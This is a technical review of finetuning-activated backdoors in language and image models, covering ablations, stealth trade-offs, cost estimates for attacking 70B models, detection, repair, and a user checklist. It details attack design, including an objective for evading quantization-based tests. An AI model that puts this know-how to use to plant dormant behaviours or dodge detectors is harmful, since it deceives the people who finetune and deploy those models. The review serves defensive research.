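### How much simulation is enough?

Gloaguen and colleagues varied the number of simulated steps in the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the ASR after the victim's finetuning:

| Simulated steps | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
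|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 35.3% | 9.5% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 40.1% | 12.1% | 29.9% |
| 100 | 37.3% | 20.3% | 34.0% |

Most of the gain comes between 5 and 25 steps. After only five steps, the copy is probably still so close to the released model that the attack loss and the stealth term cancel.

Success on PubMedQA falls slightly between 50 and 100 steps, although Gloaguen and colleagues say that it increases "consistently" with the number of steps. Doubling the number of simulated steps roughly doubles the running time, and it changes success no more than repeating the attack with the standard settings does, where success rates ranged from 40.1% to 53.3% on PubMedQA. An attacker with limited computing power could use 25 steps with little loss of success.

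For Poison-then-Hide, the attacker also chooses how many finetuned copies to optimise the trigger against. Jin and colleagues tested this with house numbers as the victim's data. One copy gave unreliable results, three did better, and more than five added little, although the result for ten copies comes from a single run. How well the attacker trains the copies matters more. A mixed set of five copies gave an ASR of 50.8%, compared with 25.8% when the copies had trained for only 250 steps and 38.3% when they had seen only a tenth of the data. The copies don't have to closely match the victim's method. In one run with copies made in other ways, such as by training only the last layer, the ASR was 58.1%.

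Li and colleagues removed parts of Dormant Backdoor one at a time, using half of the classes in Caltech101 for the attack and the other half for the victim:

| Version | Accuracy after finetuning | ASR before finetuning | ASR after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 93.8% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| Without simulated finetuning | 89.1% | 85.0% | 94.3% |
| Without the stealth term | 93.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
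| Without the term for clean accuracy | 52.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% |

Without simulation, the backdoor still works 94.3% of the time after finetuning. Simulation adds only about five points to that rate and mainly hides the backdoor before finetuning. In FAB, by contrast, an attack with too little simulation is hidden but never activates. The difference probably arises because only FAB's stealth term penalises a released model that already shows the planted behaviour.

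The last row shows that imitating a clean model at release doesn't guarantee a useful model after finetuning. The attacker also has to reward accuracy in the simulated copy. Otherwise, the victim's finetuned classifier is wrong almost half the time, and the victim will probably discard it.

### What noise adds

FAB's noise term adds very little compute, only one extra pass over 16 examples in each outer step. On PubMedQA, the attack success rate after finetuning was 40.1% for the full attack, 11.9% without noise, and 0.2% with noise but no simulated finetuning. Gloaguen and colleagues then tried several strengths of noise without simulation, and the rate never exceeded 0.2% on any of the three datasets.

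Training with noise alone does plant something. When the researchers added strong random noise to the weights of such a model, it advertised in 19.4% of its answers. But finetuning doesn't move the weights at random. In a model with a billion weights, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10^9}} \approx 0.00003$$

so the two are almost perpendicular. An attacker can lower the attack loss in most random directions without lowering it in the particular direction that the victim's training takes. The simulation supplies that direction, and the noise seems to widen the region around it in which the advertisement appears.

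Gloaguen and colleagues credit noise with most of FAB's robustness to the victim's choices, since it raised the ASR 2.5-fold on average. The benefit is uneven, though:

| Victim's training | ASR with noise | ASR without noise |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, default settings | 43.6% | 10.8% |
| PubMedQA, 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 6.3% |
| PubMedQA, linear schedule with warm-up | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| PubMedQA, LoRA | 8.8% | 7.2% |
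| PubMedQA, learning rate 1×10⁻⁵ | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| PubMedQA, logit distillation | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 12.0% | 0.8% |

Noise helps a lot when the victim uses longer training, distillation or DPO. It hardly helps with LoRA or a low learning rate, and on the other two datasets the LoRA results were slightly better without it. So noise doesn't solve FAB's problem with victims who change the weights least.

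### The surprising effect of matching data

One would expect the simulation to work best when the attacker uses the victim's own dataset. The simulated updates would then point in nearly the same direction as the real ones, and the whole method rests on predicting those updates. Yet FAB works worst when the two datasets match, as Gloaguen and colleagues' full results show:

| Attacker simulates on | Victim: PubMedQA | Victim: CodeAlpaca | Victim: OpenMathInstruct |
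|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 40.1% | 12.1% | 29.9% |
| PubMedQA | 2.1% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| CodeAlpaca | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenMathInstruct | 14.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

Gloaguen and colleagues offer no explanation. One possibility is that the attacker fits the released model too closely to the first 50 steps on that dataset. The victim trains for 2,000 steps with larger batches, which on familiar data might carry the weights through and past the region where the advertisement appears. On other data, the updates would be less regular and might leave the weights inside that region. If so, varying the length of the simulations should weaken the effect, but the published experiments don't test this.

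Alpaca was clearly the best of the four datasets tried as the attacker's data. Averaged over the three victims, the ASR was 27.4% with Alpaca and at most 6.1% with a specialised dataset. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the attacker's data should be as general as possible, but Alpaca is the only general dataset they tried. It also had other advantages, since they had trained the clean teacher on it and it makes up most of the stealth data. Testing a second general dataset would show whether Alpaca's breadth explains the result.

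### Trigger and task in the image attack

Jin and colleagues compared four triggers for Poison-then-Hide on aerial images: their own, the latent backdoor's, random noise and a wave pattern. The other three could also reach a high attack success rate during poisoning, but the victim's finetuning largely erased their effect. Optimising the trigger against finetuned copies therefore clearly helps, though such a trigger might also affect a clean finetuned model.

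Jin and colleagues also compared models saved at different levels of accuracy during poisoning. The more accurate ones tended to have a higher attack success rate (ASR) after the victim's finetuning, with a correlation of 0.54. They suggest that learning the backdoor and the real task together puts the backdoor into the same internal features as the task, which makes it harder for finetuning to erase. An attacker who watched only the ASR would stop poisoning too early, because the ASR is already above 90% when the model's accuracy at recognising pictures is still around 20%.

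They call this joint learning necessary for their attack, but the evidence is weaker than that. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation, and the more accurate models had presumably also trained for longer. A better test would be to train for the same number of steps without the ordinary task. Joint learning certainly isn't sufficient for every attack, since their version of the hibernated backdoor also learned much of the ordinary task but rarely activated, and its accuracy correlated negatively with success.

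The share of training images that the attacker poisoned made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR) after finetuning. With house numbers, the ASR was 55.5% when 1% of the images were poisoned and 62.3% when 20% were.

### Balancing stealth and strength

FAB's stealth term has to be strong enough to hide the planted behaviour but weak enough to let the attacker plant it. Gloaguen and colleagues measured this balance with the refusal attack on Phi-2, and averaged the results over five attacked models for each weight:

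| Weight of the stealth term | Refusals before finetuning | After CodeAlpaca | After OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 2.6% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 95.8% | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 24.2% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 8.5% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 22.5% |

A rough calculation shows why the lowest weight fails. If the clean teacher never refuses and the attacked model refuses a share p of requests, the model's divergence from the teacher is at least −log(1 − p) per answer, or about 3.2 at p = 0.958. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty can be as small as 0.32, which gains in the two attack terms can easily offset. With a weight of 1, the minimum penalty for the same refusals is ten times as large.

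A very strong stealth term mostly prevents the attacker from planting the behaviour. Even at a weight of 5, though, the attacked models refused 22.5% of requests after maths finetuning, more than three times the clean rate, which would count as a success by Gloaguen and colleagues' own standard. Their statement that with too large a weight "no behavior is implanted at all" is therefore too strong for any weight they tested.

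Refusals before finetuning unexpectedly rose from 5.0% to 10.0% as the weight on stealth increased from 1 to 5. The researchers suggest that the optimisation reaches a compromise in which the model refuses a little both before and after finetuning. The figures vary enough between attacked models that the increase could be partly due to chance. Still, an attacker can't assume that more weight on stealth will hide the backdoor better.

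The backdoor also takes time to become hidden. In Llama-3.2-1B, the advertisement was still visible at release after 500 outer steps but hidden after 1,000. Between 1,000 and 2,500 steps, the advertisement rate before finetuning fell only from 0.9% to 0.5%, and the rate after maths finetuning stayed between 37.2% and 42.0%. The model's score on ARC, the test of school science, didn't recover either. The second half of the standard run therefore achieved very little here. However, a run planned for only 1,000 steps might not give the same result, because the researchers saved these models during a longer run, while the learning rate was still falling.

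In Poison-then-Hide, the balance seems less delicate. Jin and colleagues varied the weights of the three terms in the hiding stage from zero to twice their normal values, and the ASR after finetuning stayed between 52.4% and 61.7%. It was lowest when they didn't suppress the trigger at all, so hiding the backdoor apparently doesn't weaken it. But they report only the ASR after finetuning for these variations, not how well each one hid the backdoor before it.

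### Larger models

Gloaguen and colleagues say computing costs kept them from testing models above 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues' survey also lists the cost as a limitation, but Lee and colleagues have since attacked models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The running time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights. At 3.5 processor-hours per billion weights, an 8B model would take about 28 processor-hours and a 70B model about 245, or some 15 hours on 16 processors. For the 70B model, the released weights, the simulated copy, its two AdamW averages and the clean teacher would take about 700 GB of memory, not counting gradients and activations. Exact unrolling through 50 steps would need 7,000 GB for the stored weights alone. With the first-order approximation, a company or a well-funded group could therefore run a single attack on a 70B model. This estimate assumes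 that 2,000 outer steps are still enough and that the first attempt succeeds, neither of which was true for Phi-2.

It is unclear whether the attack works as well on such models. Dormant Backdoor didn't weaken with size across three CLIP image encoders, with an ASR of 99.2% on the smallest and 99.9% on the largest, but even the largest has only about 300 million weights.

An attacker may also be able to skip simulation and the computation it requires. Zhan and colleagues built an attack that prepares a model for compression and merging but not for finetuning, then finetuned all the weights of an attacked Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary data. After 100 steps on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the model inserted the planted content in 71% of its answers. A second version, which needs an input trigger, reached 93%. Both rates remained high after 1,500 steps. On CodeAlpaca, the first version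 never activated in the measurements up to 400 steps, while the second peaked at 14% and then fell to zero. Without simulation, the attacker seems to have even less control over which datasets activate the behaviour.

### Has anyone used it outside the laboratory?

None of the studies described here reports a finetuning-activated backdoor in a model that someone uploaded to deceive real users. The researchers built all the attacked models themselves. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), a paper on malicious LoRA adapters, cites an evaluation that found malicious artifacts among hundreds of thousands of models on public hubs. The paper doesn't describe the artifacts or link them to finetuning, so they could have been ordinary malware packed into model files.

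The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A hub that tests models as uploaded may find nothing wrong, and a victim whose finetuned model misbehaves may well blame their own data. The attack is also getting easier to carry out, because FAB, Dormant Backdoor and Poison-then-Hide all come with published code. Gloaguen and colleagues restrict their code to research use, and Jin and colleagues don't release the backdoored models.

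Gloaguen and colleagues also argue that their three planted behaviours do little harm as they stand, and that a truly harmful one would still take an attacker significant effort. This was fair for advertisements and needless refusals, but it is less reassuring now that Lee and colleagues have used the same kind of objective to make tool-using agents follow planted instructions for fraud and cybercrime.

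## Can the hidden behaviour be detected or removed?

The attacker trains the released model not to show the hidden behaviour. The attacker can also run the public tests a defender would use, and keep training until the model passes. A defender therefore has to change the model before testing it, or wait and test the finetuned model.

A short calculation shows how little ordinary testing can achieve against a good stealth term. Suppose that the answers of the released model and a clean one differ by a KL divergence of κ per answer. A tester reads n independent answers from one of the two models and has to say which model wrote them. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance of being right is at most

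$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n\kappa}{2}}$$

With κ = 0.001 and 100 answers, this is 61%, not much better than a coin toss. Real attacked models are less well disguised. FAB, for example, makes them worse at programming and maths. But poorly done finetuning can do that too, and the drop in performance doesn't reveal what behaviour was planted.

### Disturbing the weights before finetuning

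The stealth term controls the model's behaviour at one exact setting of the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues moved the weights away from that setting in two ways and then counted the answers that contained the brand name. One way was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so quantization moves every weight to a nearby value from a short list. The other way was to add random noise of a fixed length (its norm) to each layer. The table covers three versions of the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B, all without any finetuning by a victim:

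| Change to the weights | Full attack | Attack without the noise term | Attack without simulated finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 4-bit quantization | 91.8% | 55.5% | 0.9% |
| Noise of norm 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Noise of norm 1 | 11.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Noise of norm 2 | 99.1% | 94.5% | 2.5% |
| Noise of norm 3 | 97.7% | 95.6% | 19.4% |

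Rounding and noise change the weights, so they can undo the stealth term's suppression of the advertisement, just as finetuning does. FAB's noise term trains for this directly, but the model attacked without that term also reacted strongly. Simulated finetuning alone apparently leaves the suppression so fragile that a large enough change to the weights in almost any direction breaks it.

The size of the change matters a great deal. If the values are evenly spaced over a fixed range, the gaps between them are 17 times as wide with 4 bits (16 values) as with 8 bits (256 values), and the rounding errors are 17 times as large. Near a peak in the attack loss, the drop grows with the square of the distance from the peak, so it is about 289 times as large with 4 bits. Real quantization software doesn't space the values evenly, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes the 8-bit result unsurprising.

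Noise and rounding both produced far more advertising than finetuning did in the main experiment, probably because they don't also train the model on clean answers.

This sensitivity is a problem for the attacker because many people compress a model to 4 bits to fit it into memory, and some finetune it with LoRA in that form. People who compress the model would see the advertisement straight away, and could report it before most victims had finetuned the model.

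There is little evidence, though, that disturbing the weights works as a general test. Gloaguen and colleagues tried it on one behaviour in one small model, and they knew which word to count. A tester who didn't know would probably still notice a hamburger chain mentioned in nine out of ten answers, but might miss a subtle political slant. They didn't report the test for the version that advertises only when the prompt contains "sudo". A tester who never types that keyword might see nothing, even in the disturbed model.

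They also give no figures for a clean model under the same disturbance. This hardly matters for the brand name, but it would matter for an attack on safeguards, because strong noise could damage any chat model's refusals. The tester would need to disturb a clean model by the same amount and compare the two.

Nobody has reported how the test fares against an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker could extend the stealth term to a quantized copy Q(θ) and minimise

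$$\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,S(\theta) + \lambda_{Q}\,S\big(Q(\theta)\big) + \lambda_{\text{ft}}\,L_A\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big)$$

This objective isn't contradictory, since rounding and finetuning move the weights in different directions. The attacker could treat noisy copies the same way, but would then have to give up FAB's noise term, which accounts for much of the attack's success. Evading the test might therefore weaken the attack, but until someone tries it, a clean result after disturbing the model's weights is only modest reassurance.

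### Attacks that quantization activates

An attacker can also make quantization activate the behaviour, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated for language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). This is possible because rounding maps a whole interval of weights to the same value. Suppose a model advertises when its weight w exceeds 1.8, and users round weights to whole numbers. The attacker publishes w = 1.6, which produces no advertisement. When a user quantizes the model, 1.6 becomes 2 and the advertisement appears.

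An attacker who relies on compression to activate the backdoor has an easier task than one who relies on finetuning, because the rounding rule is public and gives the same result for everyone. The attacker can therefore check the compressed model before publishing the original.

Egashira and colleagues followed this in 2025 with an attack on GGUF, a popular file format for compressed models. Zhan and colleagues' 2026 attack also responds to compression. Gloaguen and colleagues call FAB a weaker form of quantization attack because it reacts only to very coarse rounding.

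Because these attacks overlap, a defender who tests the model in the compressed form they intend to use may catch either type. But a model that passes in one format can still misbehave in another, since each format rounds the weights differently.

### Searching for the trigger

The image attacks need an input trigger as well as finetuning, so the tester has to find the trigger or notice its effects. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct it. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, takes each class t in turn and looks for a small patch that makes the model assign any picture to that class:

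$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\,t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here p is a pattern, the mask m sets how much the pattern replaces each pixel of the picture x, and the last term keeps the mask small. A clean model usually needs a large patch before it classifies pictures of beaches and forests as parking lots. An ordinary backdoor lets an unusually small patch produce the target class. Neural Cleanse flags a class whose mask is much smaller than the median.

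DECREE adapts the idea to encoders that have no classes yet. It searches for a patch that makes the encoder represent different pictures almost identically. Jin and colleagues used a version that flags the encoder if a patch covering less than a tenth of the picture is enough to do this.

In a dormant model, the shortcut doesn't work yet. The search for the target class then goes much as it does for any other class, and the released encoder may not even have a trained output for that class. Jin and colleagues ran both methods on ResNet-50 models attacked with Poison-then-Hide:

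| Method | Clean models flagged | Released attacked models flagged | Finetuned attacked models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Even the one success is doubtful, because the true target wasn't among the five classes that Neural Cleanse ranked most suspicious. The test used too few models to show that the methods never work. A method that detected 40% of attacked models would miss five in a row about 8% of the time.

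The last column matters more than the small numbers. The searches failed even on the finetuned models, where the backdoor was active and the trigger worked 87.1% of the time, so dormancy can't be the whole explanation. Both methods look for a compact patch, but the trigger is a faint pattern over the entire picture. This mismatch probably explains much of the failure after finetuning.

Li and colleagues report that Dormant Backdoor, their attack on CLIP, evades seven defences: Neural Cleanse, STRIP, GangSweep, two versions of TND, CBD and CleanCLIP. All seven caught the BadNets and Blended attacks, and three caught BadCLIP. They attribute the evasion to an assumption behind existing defences that a backdoor is already active before finetuning.

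That explanation is plausible for a released model, but the experiment gives it little support. Li and colleagues report only pass or fail for each defence, without scores, and don't say clearly whether they tested the models before or after finetuning. Before finetuning, the trigger works less than 1% of the time, so evading the defences at that stage would follow almost automatically. Evading all seven after finetuning would be a much stronger result, but dormancy wouldn't explain it. CleanCLIP is also meant to weaken backdoors rather than find them, so it isn't obvious what it means for it to flag a model. And without results for a clean CLIP, readers can't tell how often the defences raise false alarms.

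### Testing the finetuned model

If the behaviour needs no input trigger, the victim can detect it after finetuning by asking the model questions unrelated to the finetuning task. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend a full safety evaluation at this point and note that the behaviour emerges within a few hundred finetuning steps. A user could therefore test an early saved copy and stop the run if something is wrong.

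The number of answers to read depends on how often the behaviour occurs. If it appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For FAB's advertisement in Llama-3.2-1B, this gives:

| Finetuned model | Share of answers with the brand name | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, default settings | 48.3% | 5 |
| CodeAlpaca, default settings | 11.3% | 25 |
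| OpenMathInstruct, LoRA | 3.6% | 82 |
| PubMedQA, keyword version, prompts without the keyword | 0.4% | 748 |

A tester needs only a few minutes of reading in the first two cases. In the last, the tester would have to read hundreds of answers, and a single mention of McDonald's wouldn't look suspicious.

A loss of safeguards is easy to measure but harder to attribute to a backdoor, because ordinary finetuning also weakens refusals. To tell whether a backdoor is responsible, the user has to finetune a clean copy of the same base model on the same data and compare the two. For a small model, this takes one more short training run. Even if the comparison reveals no attack, the user learns that the finetuned model's safeguards need repair.

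Image classifiers need other methods, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. DeDe tries to filter out triggered pictures as they arrive. It trains a decoder to rebuild pictures from the encoder's representations and rejects those it rebuilds badly. Against Poison-then-Hide, DeDe cut the attack success rate (ASR) on ResNet-50 from 87.1% to 17.7%, but it did so by rejecting pictures almost at random. It kept only 21.2% of clean pictures, and the attack still worked on 95.6% of the triggered pictures that got through. Dividing 17.7 by 95.6 suggests that about 18.5% of triggered pictures got through, nearly the same share as for clean ones.

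CLIP-Inspector did much better. It was designed for prompt-tuned CLIP models, and Jin and colleagues adapted it to fully finetuned ones. It reconstructs a trigger using pictures unrelated to the model's task, then uses that trigger to repair the model. It flagged all five attacked CLIP models. After the repair, accuracy was 95.1% and the real trigger worked 2.15% of the time. About that share of pictures belongs to the target class anyway, so the trigger had practically stopped working.

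This is the clearest success of any defence against these attacks, and it shows that trigger inversion can work even with a faint pattern. However, the 95% accuracy means that Jin and colleagues repaired finetuned models, since the released ones scored only about 2%, so the result doesn't show whether the method can find the backdoor while it is dormant. The method also works only for CLIP, and they don't report how many clean CLIP models it would flag or whether the backdoor returns when someone finetunes a repaired model again.

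### Removing the backdoor

The possibility of a return matters because backdoors came back after other repairs. Jin and colleagues tested three on ResNet-50 with the aerial pictures of RESISC:

- Fine-pruning switches off the parts of the network that respond least to clean pictures, here 20% of the channels in the later layers. It assumes that a backdoor hides in parts the ordinary task doesn't use.
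- MIMIC trains the suspect encoder to imitate a reference encoder. It gives more weight to the layers that share the most information with the final representation.
- MARTINI reconstructs triggered pictures and retrains the model to label them correctly.

After each repair, the model was finetuned on clean pictures, as a user would do to restore its accuracy or adapt it to a task. Without any repair, the trigger worked 87.1% of the time after finetuning.

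| Repair | Applied to | ASR after repair | ASR after clean finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Released model | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Fine-pruning | Finetuned model | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Released model | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Released model | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Finetuned model | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Finetuned model | 2.9% | 25.1% |
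| MARTINI | Model with an active backdoor | 99.9% | 81.5% |

Pruning the finetuned model lowered its accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%, so some of the apparent improvement came from general damage to the model. Further finetuning restored the accuracy to 92.4% but also brought back much of the backdoor. This fits Jin and colleagues' view that their attack places the backdoor in the same internal features as the real task. If so, removing idle channels misses most of the backdoor, and retraining on the task strengthens what is left.

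The trigger worked only 0.01% of the time in the released models before repair, so there was no active backdoor to reduce. Their low rates straight after repair therefore don't show whether the repair helped. Only the last column does. A fair test of a defence against these attacks has to include another round of finetuning.

MIMIC with a clean reference gave the best result of the three, 6.7%, which is not far above chance. But a user who has a clean encoder of the same type could finetune that one instead. A pruned encoder is a more realistic reference, and with it the backdoor returned to between 25% and 48%. These averages are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the 48% figure is 25 points either way.

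MARTINI reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 62.0% but left the ASR at almost 100%, so its 81.5% isn't a rebound. Jin and colleagues say they applied it to a finetuned model, but the starting accuracy of 92.2% and ASR of 99.5% match those of the poisoned model before the hiding stage. They probably tested MARTINI on that model, which would make this a test against an ordinary active backdoor.

There is even less evidence about removing hidden behaviour from language models. Finetuning on Alpaca didn't activate FAB's advertisement, so training on clean answers to general questions might remove the backdoor. But Gloaguen and colleagues didn't then finetune those models on maths or medicine to see whether the advertisement appeared. To restore lost safeguards, defenders could try the ten safety examples that repaired an unattacked Llama in Guo and colleagues' experiments. This would take little effort,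 but nobody has shown that ten examples are enough for a model that an attacker designed to lose its safeguards.

### Detectors designed for other backdoors

Several recent methods look inside a language model for signs of a backdoor without assuming a particular trigger. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers gave a clean model and a backdoored copy the same triggered prompts and looked for the features that differed most between the two.

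Mahmoud and colleagues found five features in Qwen3-8B that ranked among the top ten for at least two of three different backdoors. These features also influenced backdoors that hadn't been used to find them. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success of an attack on sentiment labels by 96%, and suppressing another completely stopped a backdoor that caused refusals. For a backdoor that the attacker had written directly into the weights, suppressing the best feature reduced success by only 42%. The researchers then trained a small classifier on such features to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, and it also worked on backdoors absent from its training data.

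All of these backdoors responded to their triggers from the start. In a dormant model, the trigger changes nothing yet, so the features may not activate. After finetuning, the keyword version of FAB behaves much like an ordinary backdoor, and the classifier might well recognise it. The classifier has less evidence for detecting the plain advertising attack, because there are no triggered prompts to compare with clean ones. Amplifying the shared features in a released model is worth trying. In Qwen3-8B, amplifying a feature sometimes produced the planted behaviour without the trigger, and it might do the same in a dormant model.

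In activation-matched finetuning, the defender trains a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The idea is that a backdoor requires extra computation to recognise its trigger, which the reference can't learn from ordinary prompts. The tests so far used backdoors that were already active. A dormant model may not need to recognise anything until the victim finetunes it, so the method could find nothing at release and much more after finetuning. The chat models and agents that Lee and colleagues attacked for their work on defences would be good test cases for both approaches.

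### What a user can check

Someone who plans to finetune a downloaded model can combine several of these checks:

| Check | Evidence that it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the original developer's files instead of a stranger's modified copy | Follows from the attack, which needs control of the published weights | A dishonest developer |
| Test a 4-bit or noisy copy, next to a clean model with the same change | One behaviour in one small language model | Unknown keywords, and attackers who expect the test |
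| Finetune for a few hundred steps on the real data, then ask general questions | FAB's behaviours appeared this early | Behaviours with a trigger, or ones that appear later |
| Test the finished model outside its task, next to a clean model with the same finetuning | The FAB experiments on three behaviours | Behaviours with a trigger, and rare ones |
| Run CLIP-Inspector on a finetuned CLIP model | Five attacked models, all flagged and repaired | Other kinds of model; false alarms unknown |

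The trial run should use the data the user intends to train on, because an attacker can make the backdoor respond only to a particular victim's kind of data, as Ning and colleagues did. The user should also repeat the general questions whenever they finetune the model again, since a behaviour that stays dormant after training on one dataset may appear after training on the next.

If a check finds signs of a backdoor, the user should finetune a trusted copy of the base model instead, because most of the repairs tested so far left a backdoor that further training could revive. Gloaguen and colleagues also ask users to report odd behaviour to the hub that hosts the model, including inconsistent benchmark results and changes that appear after quantization or finetuning.
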